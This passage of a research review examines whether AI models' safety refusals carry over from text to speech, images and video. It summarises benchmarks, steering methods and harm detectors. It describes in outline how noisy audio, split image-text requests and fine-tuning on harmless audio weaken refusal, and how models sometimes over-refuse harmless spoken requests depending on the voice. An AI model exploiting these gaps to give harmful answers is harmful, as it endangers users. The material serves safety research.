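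The layer with the closest match varied with the design of the audio components. On the two tests that depended mainly on words, it was layer 22 in Qwen2.5-Omni and layer 35 or 38 in SALMONN, whose adapter compresses speech to about three vectors per second. SALMONN could usually find the right part of the transcript but not the exact word. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the language model does more of the matching when the adapter discards detail. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the sample has only four models and they also differ in backbone and depth.

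In Qwen2.5-Omni, refusal depended most on layers 15 to 18, which come before the point where sounds and words match most closely. Refusal apparently doesn't require each slice of sound to match its written equivalent first. Foo and Lee computed their direction at the end of the request, where the model can combine information from the whole recording. It could recognise a harmful request there even if the individual sounds match their words poorly. Roh and colleagues also describe audio and text as occupying overlapping regions in this model, and further training on either, even with harmless content, weakened its refusal signal.

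### When the danger is in the voice

A model could refuse a spoken request for bomb-making instructions from the transcript alone. It needs more than the transcript when the words are harmless and the risk comes from who is speaking or what is happening around them. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of request in English and Chinese.

Models refused the same harmfully worded requests about as often in speech as in text. The speech included clear versions and versions with varied speakers and background sounds, so the result extends beyond a single clean synthetic voice. This is what one would expect if the backbone's text-trained refusal also governs speech.

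The results were much worse when only the sound signalled danger. In one task, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. In others, an agitated person asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. A good answer would send the child to an adult or discourage the driver, but models often answered as if nothing were unusual, even though the prompt included a reminder that the speaker and surroundings might matter.

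Wang and colleagues checked whether the speech models failed because they could not produce a safe response or could not detect the cue. Text models responded appropriately when the transcript included a note such as "The speaker is a child", and so did the leading speech models when the cue was written down. Those speech models also usually identified the child's voice when asked about it directly, but they failed to apply the safe response when the cue was only audible. Most of the audio was synthetic, but key tests with human recordings showed the same pattern.

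Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues may help explain these failures. It found that early layers of audio models represent tone and other features of the voice, but middle layers focus on the words and progressively suppress those features. In Foo and Lee's models, refusal depended on middle and late layers, so a child's voice may have largely faded from the representation by the time it could affect the answer. This doesn't explain how the models can still identify the voice when asked, and no one seems to have tested the connection directly.

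The sound of a voice can still change how a model responds to the same words. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured refusals of harmless spoken requests that seem harmful, varying the delivery while keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a neutral voice and 44.5% in a happy one. It refused 49.8% in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. Faster speech increased refusals in Gemini 2.5 and reduced them in MiMo-V2-Omni. A model that worked only from an accurate transcript wouldn't behave this way, though some of the variation could come from misheard words.

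### Human voices and irrelevant noise

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) contains harmful requests collected from human speakers in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In half of the design, a person reads a harmful statement or request aloud and a short written question follows. In the other half, the harmful request is written and the audio contains only silence, background noise or a babble of voices. About a third of the items concern stereotypes instead of dangerous acts.

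The researchers separated answers that were safe because the model recognised the problem from those that were safe only because it misunderstood the request, and put borderline answers in a middle category. The table gives percentages for five of the eight models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Model | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe by accident | Understood and safe |
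|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 79.4 |
| Voxtral | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 | 58.9 |

GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers, but nearly a tenth of its answers were harmless only because it misunderstood the request. Qwen3-Omni recognised more of the requests and handled them safely. A low rate of harmful answers to speech can therefore overstate how well refusal has carried over, and that rate could rise as a model gets better at understanding speech.

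Savoldi and colleagues also found that merely including audio led to more problematic answers than text alone, with signs of a further increase when the harmful content was spoken. Zhang and colleagues' blank images had a similar effect on some vision-language models but made others stricter. The unsafe rate also varied by language, from 5.1% in English to 10.0% in the other four languages. Real voices make this a more realistic test than synthetic speech, but the speakers were reading aloud, so the recordings don't capture how people may hesitate, hint or change their minds when they ask for something dangerous in conversation.

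### The same request in 24 forms

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, converted 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, images, video and synthetic speech. To avoid counting misunderstanding as safety, they first asked each model to describe the input and kept only the cases it understood. They then combined the share of harmful answers, A, and the share of refusals, R, into a score:

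safety = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

A second score, exp(−5σ), measures consistency, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's safety scores across the 24 forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.82 for consistency and 0.78 for average safety. A model can also score high on consistency if it answers harmful requests in every modality. Unified-IO 2 was the most consistent model, at 0.83, but had the lowest average safety of the eleven models, at 0.30.

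Their most relevant experiment tested whether new safety training in text changes how a model responds to speech. They trained copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and audio, on four safety datasets, none of which contained audio. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers among inputs the model understood.

| Safety training added | Text | Speech with written instruction | Picture of words with written instruction |
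|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 49.8 | 62.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 26.8 | 40.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 36.5 | 50.4 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 16.9 | 13.6 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 16.9 | 15.6 |

Text-only training reduced harmful answers to spoken requests by 46% with one dataset and 27% with the other. This is more direct evidence of transfer than a similarity between directions, because the researchers changed only the text training and measured the effect on speech. But the transfer was incomplete. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the model refused outright about 39% of spoken requests both before and after training, so it mostly gave safer answers without refusing more often.

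The datasets with images did better on speech than the text-only ones, although they had almost the same effect as HH-Harmless on text. This may be because, in the speech condition, Pan and colleagues put the harmful phrase in the recording and kept the written instruction neutral. Training on harmful images may teach a model to look for harmful content outside the written instruction, and that lesson would apply to recordings too.

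Splitting the request could also help explain why the gap between text and speech is large here, while Wang and colleagues, who presented the same request in each modality, found similar refusal rates. A speech model may apply its text safety training well to a complete spoken request but less well to one split between a recording and a written instruction. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation would need a direct test.

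Adding noise to the speech made some models give harmful answers more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 5.9% of single-modality inputs on average, but to 50.8% of inputs that paired noisy speech with a written instruction. Pan and colleagues counted only inputs that the model could describe correctly, so simply failing to hear the words is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What developers have measured

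OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes some of the strongest published claims that refusal carries over from text to speech. OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio and reported that the voice model avoided unsafe output in 99% of text tests and 100% of audio tests. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 89% and 91%, respectively. OpenAI also compared responses to 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour.

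The scores were so close to 100% that the tests could have missed a gap between text and speech on harder requests. OpenAI noted that synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. It had also trained GPT-4o on varied voices and taught it some refusals specific to audio, such as declining to identify a person by voice, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the refusal behaviour came from text training.

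In these tests, OpenAI scored transcripts of the spoken answers, a method that can miss changes in delivery. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) examined replies to users who sought a closer relationship with the model. The wording often pointed to sources of help and would pass a transcript check, but the voice became lower, softer and faster, and listeners noticed. The difference between text and voice was concentrated in conversations about self-harm and suicide.

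OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) includes tests on recordings from users who agreed to share them. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model that previously powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Category | Real recordings, old → new | Synthetic speech, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
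| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the old model on synthetic speech and lower on real recordings, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic speech show transfer "for clear, intentionally constructed risks" and may not hold in ordinary use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous. The comparison probably also favours the new model, because OpenAI built the tests around cases the old one handled badly, and even a model of equal quality would tend to do better on those.

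These figures compare voice models with each other, not voice with text. Even if OpenAI had included a comparison with text, GPT-Live-1's scores would be weak evidence about whether safety behaviour carries over from text, because the model also received its own safety training and can pass difficult work to other OpenAI models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a voice model released in March, lists safety policies and types of evaluation but no safety scores for voice or text. Savoldi and colleagues found that only 11 of 38 speech models came with documented safety evaluations, and almost all of those evaluations were only in English.

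## When harm is recognised but not refused, or appears only when image and text are combined

The speech models that Wang and colleagues tested could usually identify a child's voice when asked, yet they often answered the child as they would an adult. If a model can represent a danger without acting on it, bringing its image or audio representations closer to its text representations may not make it safer. The clearest evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing comes from text-only models.

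### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A chat model places each request inside a template, so a few fixed tokens come between the user's last word and the answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, where they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When a model answered a harmful request, the activation at the end of the request was closer to those for other harmful requests, while the activation at the end of the template was closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. The first position therefore seems to reflect what the request is about, and the second how the model will respond.

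Another explanation is that the model misjudged these requests by the time it reached the end of the template. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each position and added it to harmless requests. Both directions caused refusals. They then appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Because refusals also often begin with "No", this is better evidence that the two directions differ than that the refusal direction left the model's judgement unaffected.

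Some prompts written to get past safety training lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. A detector that read the harm signal inside Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion-based prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Zhao and colleagues note that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A refusal direction derived from text might therefore work on many kinds of images even if recognition of harm carries over for only some of them.

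Unfamiliar languages pose a similar problem to unfamiliar modalities, because safety training included fewer requests in either form. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that text models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages (those with plentiful training data) and 43.9% in low-resource languages. A harm direction computed from the high-resource languages still identified harmful requests in the low-resource ones, even when the models answered them.

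Removing that direction also reduced refusal in the well-resourced languages, so it did affect behaviour. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm direction in a multilingual model was almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal. The two results can be compatible, because a signal in the middle layers can trigger a change in a different direction later on. Not every readable signal has such an effect, however, as Foo and Lee found for speech.

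### Training on harmless audio

Roh and colleagues showed how easily audio models can stop refusing harmful spoken requests. They trained three models further on harmless recordings, mostly spoken factual questions, while keeping the audio encoders frozen, then tested them on 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The table gives the percentage of these requests that drew harmful answers. The middle column covers training on three amounts of randomly chosen recordings, and the last gives the worst result in any of their tests.

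| Model | Before training | After random recordings | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9–32.7 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9–24.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2–12.3 | 37.7 |

The 87% figure is an extreme case, but random recordings also did considerable damage. The models' scores on a spoken reasoning test changed by between −5.3 and +0.7 percentage points, so they were still working.

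According to Roh and colleagues, the trained models still detect harm but no longer refuse. The refusal signal collapsed in Audio Flamingo 3, where the average projection onto the refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34 in the two cases they describe. The evidence for detection is less direct, because the researchers inferred that it survived and did not train a probe to check. Frozen encoders guarantee that the backbone receives the same information about the sound, but recognising a request for help with a crime probably happens largely in the backbone, which the training changed. Their refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also fragile, because it depends heavily on the only one of the 520 requests that the original model answered.

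One of their remedies provides better evidence that the models recognise harm. A written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests reduced harmful answers from 65.6% to zero in one trained version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. A model has to recognise which requests are harmful to follow this instruction selectively, but the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well.

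The other remedy was to screen the harmless recordings before training. In every test, Audio Flamingo 3 gave fewer harmful answers after training on the screened data than before. Results for Kimi-Audio were mixed, and Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in all but one of 12 comparisons. Roh and colleagues suggest that almost any further training disturbs a model that gives so few harmful answers to begin with.

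They also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same recordings. In Audio Flamingo 3, text training reduced the rate of harmful answers to speech from 7.7% to 2.1%, while audio training raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training increased the rate, text more than audio (16.4% compared with 9.4%).

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model converts sound. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3 compresses it into a region far from text, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on with little change, so that speech and text overlap. If they are right, a closer match between modalities can let damage to refusal carry over from text to speech, as well as refusal itself. This fits the common-backbone view, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

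Roh and colleagues contrast their audio models with text models, in which they say further training overwrites both detection and refusal. But when Zhao and colleagues trained text models to accept harmful requests, the internal harm signal hardly changed. Audio models are therefore probably not the only ones that can recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

Some training data did little to weaken safety. After training on recordings paired with written-out reasoning, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers about 8% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni about 1%, close to their rates before training. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply, then changed course while reasoning about the ethics of the request. Writing out an ethical concern may help a model act on it.

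### Noticing a danger without acting on it

Vision-language models also fail after noticing a danger. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the danger and 53.3% when the danger depended on the image. The second figure matches the model's result on SIUO, a benchmark in which the picture and the text are each harmless on their own. If the figure comes from SIUO, the drop reflects a harder judgement as well as a change of modality.

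The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe answers, half from SIUO and half from VLSBench, where the picture is harmful and the text isn't. Of these answers, 37% showed no sign that the model had noticed the risk. For example, one gave general advice on communicating under pressure when the picture showed a woman pointing a gun at a man. The other 63% mentioned the risky content but missed its implication. When asked how to swap the parts of a "mechanical item", the model said the item was a firearm and then gave tips for swapping the parts.

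A model could notice the gun and not mention it, so the 37% is an upper estimate of failures to notice. Some cases are also debatable as safety failures. In one, the user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture shows that the friend has only one hand. The model's cheerful invitation is tactless, but most people wouldn't call it dangerous.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, found a similar gap for video. Six models labelled the content of videos correctly 81–96% of the time, but gave harmful answers to 48.3% of harmful videos when the accompanying question sounded harmless and 35.8% when it was openly harmful. Models that understood the videos better were not consistently safer. In all six models, harmful text alone produced a higher projection onto the refusal direction than a harmful video with a harmless question did.

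Prompting the models to describe any harmful visual elements before deciding whether to answer reduced harmful answers from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models could evidently extract enough information from the videos to refuse when prompted to use it. As with the audio remedy, this result doesn't show how often the prompt would block harmless inputs.

### Harmless text with a harmless picture

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) classifies combinations of image and text into five types. In one, everything is safe. In three others, the image, the text or both are unsafe. In the fifth, the image and text are each safe but become unsafe together, so checking them separately misses the harm.

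Take two photographs of a box of tablets, one with the user's current prescription label and one with a notice recalling the tablets as contaminated. Combine each with two requests:

| Photograph | "Help me remember tonight's dose" | "Help me stop taking these" |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription label | safe | risky |
| Recall notice | risky | safe |

Suppose a model gives each photograph and each request its own harm score, adds the two scores, and warns the user if the total exceeds a threshold T. To get the table right, each risky pair must score above T and each safe pair at most T, so the two risky pairs must total more than 2T and the two safe pairs at most 2T. But both totals contain the same four scores, so they are equal. No choice of scores can work, however accurately the model judges each part, so the model has to represent how the request relates to the picture.

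Perfect alignment between images and captions wouldn't solve this either. If someone replaced the photographs with accurate captions, the model would still have to make the same four judgements, which safety training on text could teach only if it covered relations of this kind.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested such judgements with pairs of inputs that differ in a single detail. In 57 pairs, only one word of the request changes. For example, a picture of a railing at a cliff edge comes with a question about standing "behind" or "beyond" it. In another 60 pairs, only a small part of the picture changes, such as the colour of a traffic light. Three models classified each combination as safe or unsafe.

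| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed, judged correctly (of 57) | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Same pairs, caption instead of picture | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| Picture changed, judged correctly (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Picture changed, edit seen in both versions | 51 | 48 | 48 |

Replacing the picture with a caption made little difference on the first set, so the way the models process images doesn't explain most of the errors there. On the second set, the models usually detected the detail that changed but often failed to use it. They classified 78 unsafe pictures as safe, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a yes-or-no question about the dangerous detail. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but the count was still 54 when the models also had to answer correctly for the safe version of the picture.

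Ordinary safety data may not teach this kind of judgement. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) points out that training on preferred answers shows a model how to respond, but not whether the image matters or how it changes the meaning of the request. Its dataset adds contrasting images to supply that information. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) uses sets of two images and two requests, much like the tablet example, to specify which judgements should change. It also cites evidence that judging an image and text together is difficult for models even when they classify each correctly on its own.

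### Where the evidence gets lost

To find where a model loses track of the danger, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe version of each input into the unsafe one and checked which copies changed the verdict. The verdict depended on the word or image region that differed between the two versions in early layers, on the text that followed it in middle layers, and on the final token before the answer in later layers.

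At the layer where the verdict came to depend on the final token, one direction in that token's representation controlled it. A direction computed from the picture pairs changed verdicts on the word pairs, and vice versa, which is good evidence that pictures and words feed into a shared decision. When a model detected a danger in an image but its verdict did not reflect it, the information had not passed from the image to the text after it, so the final token's representation moved too little along the verdict direction.

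Strengthening attention from that text to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe" recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while none of four other methods recovered more than 18. These results support the common-backbone view, in which a shared decision works only if evidence from the new modality reaches it. However, the models were asked for yes-or-no verdicts, and a correct verdict might not lead to a refusal, since recognising harm is separate from refusing in text models.

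Xiao and colleagues also explain missed dangers by weak attention to the image, but their figures are hard to interpret. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text, while harmful-looking image tokens received 2.98% of the attention that went to the image. These percentages have different denominators, so the gap could arise without any neglect of the image. For example, if a request has 20 tokens and an image has 1,000, equal attention to every token would give one harmful word 5% of the text's share and ten harmful image tokens 1% of the image's share. The attention experiment by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues is stronger evidence because they changed the attention and measured the effect.

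### Transferring the response to harmful text

Xiao and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal from text. They collected harmful written requests that a model reliably refused and risky image-text inputs that it failed to refuse, then computed

v = (average activation on refused harmful text) − (average activation on missed image-text risks)

Adding v to the missed inputs at many layers made a refusal more likely, but it often did the same for harmless inputs. To make the effect more selective, the researchers measured how much v raised the log-odds of a refusing first word on each kind of input, then chose the layer and token position with the largest difference. For example, they would prefer a vector that raises the log-odds by 4 for risky inputs and 1 for harmless ones, a difference of 3, to one that raises them by 5 and 4, a difference of 1. The most selective layers were around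 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 15 in Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers that most directly produced refusals.

They then adjusted the vector while keeping the model frozen. This preserved the vector's effect on risky inputs and reduced its effect on harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after they added the adjusted vector.

| Benchmark | Source of the danger | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
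|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | combination only | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| HoliSafe | combination only | 56.7 → 19.4 | 82.2 → 21.6 |
| FigStep | words in a picture | 28.6 → 8.2 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
| HoliSafe | picture | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| HoliSafe | text | 33.3 → 8.0 | 52.2 → 16.5 |

The method worked least well on HoliSafe's harmful pictures. HoliSafe was scored by searching the answers for refusal phrases, so some answers without one may still have been safe.

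After steering, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on SIUO that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. The share that were safe but unhelpful fell from about 15% to about 10%, so the improvement wasn't just a rise in blanket refusals.

Two of the paper's other results come from benchmarks that also supplied examples for creating the vector. Unsafe answers on VLSBench fell from 34.1% to 1.5% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but 300 of the benchmark's examples had been used to create the vector. All of MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, served as the harmless training examples, so the model's steady score there (64.4 before, 65.0 after) is weak evidence about other harmless inputs. Fairer checks were still encouraging. A vector built from SIUO instead of VLSBench reduced unsafe answers on VLSBench to 3.2%, and scores on two other general tests fell only slightly.

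Removing a modality shift did not have the same benefit. Xiao and colleagues tested ShiftDC, the method from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, which subtracts the part of the shift that affects safety. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced unsafe answers on SIUO only from 46.7% to 42.5%, and raised them from 56.7% to 86.5% on HoliSafe cases where the danger comes from combining image and text. This would make sense if the model is missing the relation between the picture and the request, because a correction shared by all images cannot provide it.

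Deriving the vector requires examples of the image-text risks that the model misses, whereas D'Incà and colleagues derive their refusal direction from text alone. The final adjustment uses these examples again. The method also requires a model that already refuses harmful text reliably. The result shows that developers can use a model's response to text to improve its handling of images, but they need some multimodal safety data.

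### Refusing for a different reason

A refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a problem. Suresh and colleagues tested three models on harmless questions that the pictures couldn't answer, then had a language model sort each refusal by whether it cited missing evidence, safety, or no clear reason. Without special instructions, the three models never cited safety, but 5–10% of all their answers were refusals with no clear reason.

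An instruction to decline when the picture lacked evidence raised refusals by 19–45 percentage points. A vaguer instruction to refuse any question that "should not be answered" raised them by 18–41 points. The questions were harmless, so an instruction about harmful requests had a smaller effect, as it should have, of between −2 and +13 points. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it reduced refusals in two of the models and increased them by 15 points in the third. The refusal rate therefore depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, as well as on whether the model could detect that evidence was missing.

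Supervised training on example answers had a larger effect, raising refusal from 14–35% to 88–95%, though up to 31% of the answers combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. The researchers also computed a steering direction from questions that each model naturally refused or answered. Adding it raised refusals by 1–15 points across all 21 combinations of model and instruction, and no model refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture. Random directions had no clear effect. But only 43–82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, so even this fairly selective direction produced some refusals without the right reason.

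Checking the reason a model gives for refusing a harmful image, and separately asking it what the image shows, would help testers distinguish recognised harm from missing evidence.

### Agreement before the decision

The gap between recognition and action may also limit how much convergence can help safety. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models (CKA) fell from 0.875 before that point to 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. But the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

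The models also had some information in common about whether an answer would be correct, but made little use of it. A probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model's answer was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the information that the probes relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the test.

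If refusal follows the same pattern, two separately trained networks could both recognise that a request concerns a bomb and still differ in the layers that determine whether to help. But the evidence comes only from text models solving reasoning problems and includes no harmful requests.

Supporters of shared structure can point out that transferred directions restore some refusals. Inside one multimodal model, text and images pass through the same later layers, so differences between models are no obstacle, and Xiao and colleagues' vector made those layers respond to many dangers they had missed. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a refusal direction from another model into Falcon-Mamba, where it controlled refusal about as well as Falcon-Mamba's own direction. But both results required researchers to intervene, and Qwen3-VL-8B still gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the SIUO requests with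 Xiao and colleagues' vector added.

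## Harm detectors, removed knowledge and other safety properties across modalities

If a model recognises harm in images and recordings more reliably than it refuses it, developers could use a separate classifier on the model's activations to decide whether to refuse. This requires only the weakest form of carrying over, in which harm can be read from the activations, so it should work across modalities more easily than refusal does. Other safety properties need a stronger form. A fact that developers remove through text should stay removed when someone asks about it with a photograph, and harmful behaviour that a model learns from images might also appear in text.

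### Classifiers that read harm from activations

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built harm detectors on the layers where modalities agree best. To find these layers, they ran pictures and captions through a multimodal model and computed a score for each layer:

U = (average cosine similarity of an image and its own caption) − (average cosine similarity of an image and another image's caption)

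If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.90 at one layer and mismatched pairs 0.88, U is only 0.02. A layer with averages of 0.60 and 0.35 has a U of 0.25, so it is the better choice even though its similarities are lower. The best layer for images was layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B, and the best for speech was layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni.

A small classifier trained on activations from the chosen layer caught an average of 95.4% of harmful requests across six sets of image attacks. VLMGuard, a rival detector trained on the same examples, caught 88.7%. For speech, accuracy ranged from 82% to 99% across nine test sets. The image figures are detection rates on collections of attacks, so they don't measure how often the classifier flags harmless pictures. The harmful training examples came from attack datasets and the harmless ones from a general test of ability, so the classifier may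 partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. It didn't flag every picture, though, and caught only 0.4% of those in which the request was written in base64, a code made of letters and digits.

Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on image requests and the speech classifier on speech, so neither result shows transfer from text. In their closest test of transfer, they trained a classifier on half of 73 languages and ciphers, and it averaged 81.9% accuracy on the other half. The evidence for choosing a well-aligned layer also comes only from text, where the layer with the highest U averaged 73.4% accuracy on four toxicity tests, compared with 59–68% for three other layers. No published study seems to have trained a harm classifier only on text and tested it on images, although the text-derived direction in MARS sorts images in a similar way.

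The place where representations align best may not be the best place to read harm. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes from one language model to another, and found that better alignment between the models didn't mean better transfer. Mean-shift probes, which use the difference between two averages, as the refusal direction does, transferred best on its main tasks. These transfers were between models, so the same may not hold between modalities within one model.

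Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, used the model's own vocabulary instead of a trained classifier to detect harmful prompts. They listed words common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable". At each layer, they converted the activation at the end of the prompt into word scores, much as Xu and colleagues did, then measured how closely these scores matched a vector with 1 for each refusal word and 0 for the rest. The table shows how well the resulting score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

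| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

In each model, one image set gave the best score and the other gave the worst or nearly the worst, so the choice of test mattered more than the modality. Jiang and colleagues built the word list from responses to harmful image-text prompts, so the method isn't purely textual. It also measures the model's tendency to refuse rather than harm itself. A model that recognised a danger without tending to refuse would score low, which is when a separate detector would be most useful. The refusal signal peaked at later layers when a disguised request came with a generated image, and later peaks were associated with more successful attacks.

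A detector can avoid some of these difficulties by waiting until the model has started to answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) developed its harm signal on text models and reports that the signal also separated harmful from harmless outputs in three vision-language models under image attacks. Classifying the answer is an easier test than recognising harm in the image, because the answer is text whatever the input.

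Other developers build guard models for text, images, video and audio. *OmniGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to the work by Verma and colleagues, trains one on all four, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers the same four. The larger version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* had an F1 score for detecting harmful responses of 75.0% in text tests and 70.6% in image tests. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The tests differ in content, so the gap may not be due to modality.

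### Features that respond to words and pictures

Detectors look for one property that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds many at once by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each w is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in the activation x. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that each direction, called a feature, is more likely to stand for something a person can name.

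In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained such dictionaries, with up to 34 million features, on a middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained them only on text, but many of the features also responded to images. According to Anthropic's summary, features responded to pictures of a thing as well as to its name in many languages. This is good evidence that a finished multimodal model uses some of the same directions for words and pictures. We can infer little from it about separately trained networks, because Claude 3 Sonnet had already learned to process images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found overlapping image and text features, but its evidence is qualitative.

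A feature that responds to a picture doesn't necessarily control what the model says about it. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested for such control in LLaVA-Next, using 50 random pairs of object classes. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation for photographs of one class from the average for the other, then added the difference to every image token. The model's answers moved predictably towards the new class. For example, when they steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

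They then tried two kinds of vector derived from text. One was the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the two class names as its next word. The other was the difference between its activations when it reads the two names. Neither worked better than a random vector.

The depth at which features become shared may help explain this. Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of text and image tokens, and found that features were mostly separate in early layers and increasingly shared in deeper ones. But when they set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed coherent. The model may therefore have already copied what it needs from the image tokens by the time they resemble text. However, coherence is a weak check, since a description can be fluent but not match the image.

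Rajaram and colleagues' text vectors failed in LLaVA-Next, but those from Xing and colleagues and from Gan and colleagues did change answers about pictures. The two successful groups averaged over many sentences or stories, while Rajaram and colleagues used bare class names, which may represent a word more than the thing it names.

Developers can also train an adapter to make the features match. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) required the adapter to produce vectors that a dictionary trained on text could reconstruct. Steering with text features then changed how the model processed images, and it worked better than steering the vision encoder. This supports the common-backbone view, since control depended on how the researchers trained the adapter.

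### Harmful answers unlearned through text

Machine unlearning means further training that removes the effect of particular data or knowledge from a model without training it again from scratch. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether unlearning in text alone could stop a vision-language model from giving harmful answers to images. They trained only the language model, on text, to minimise

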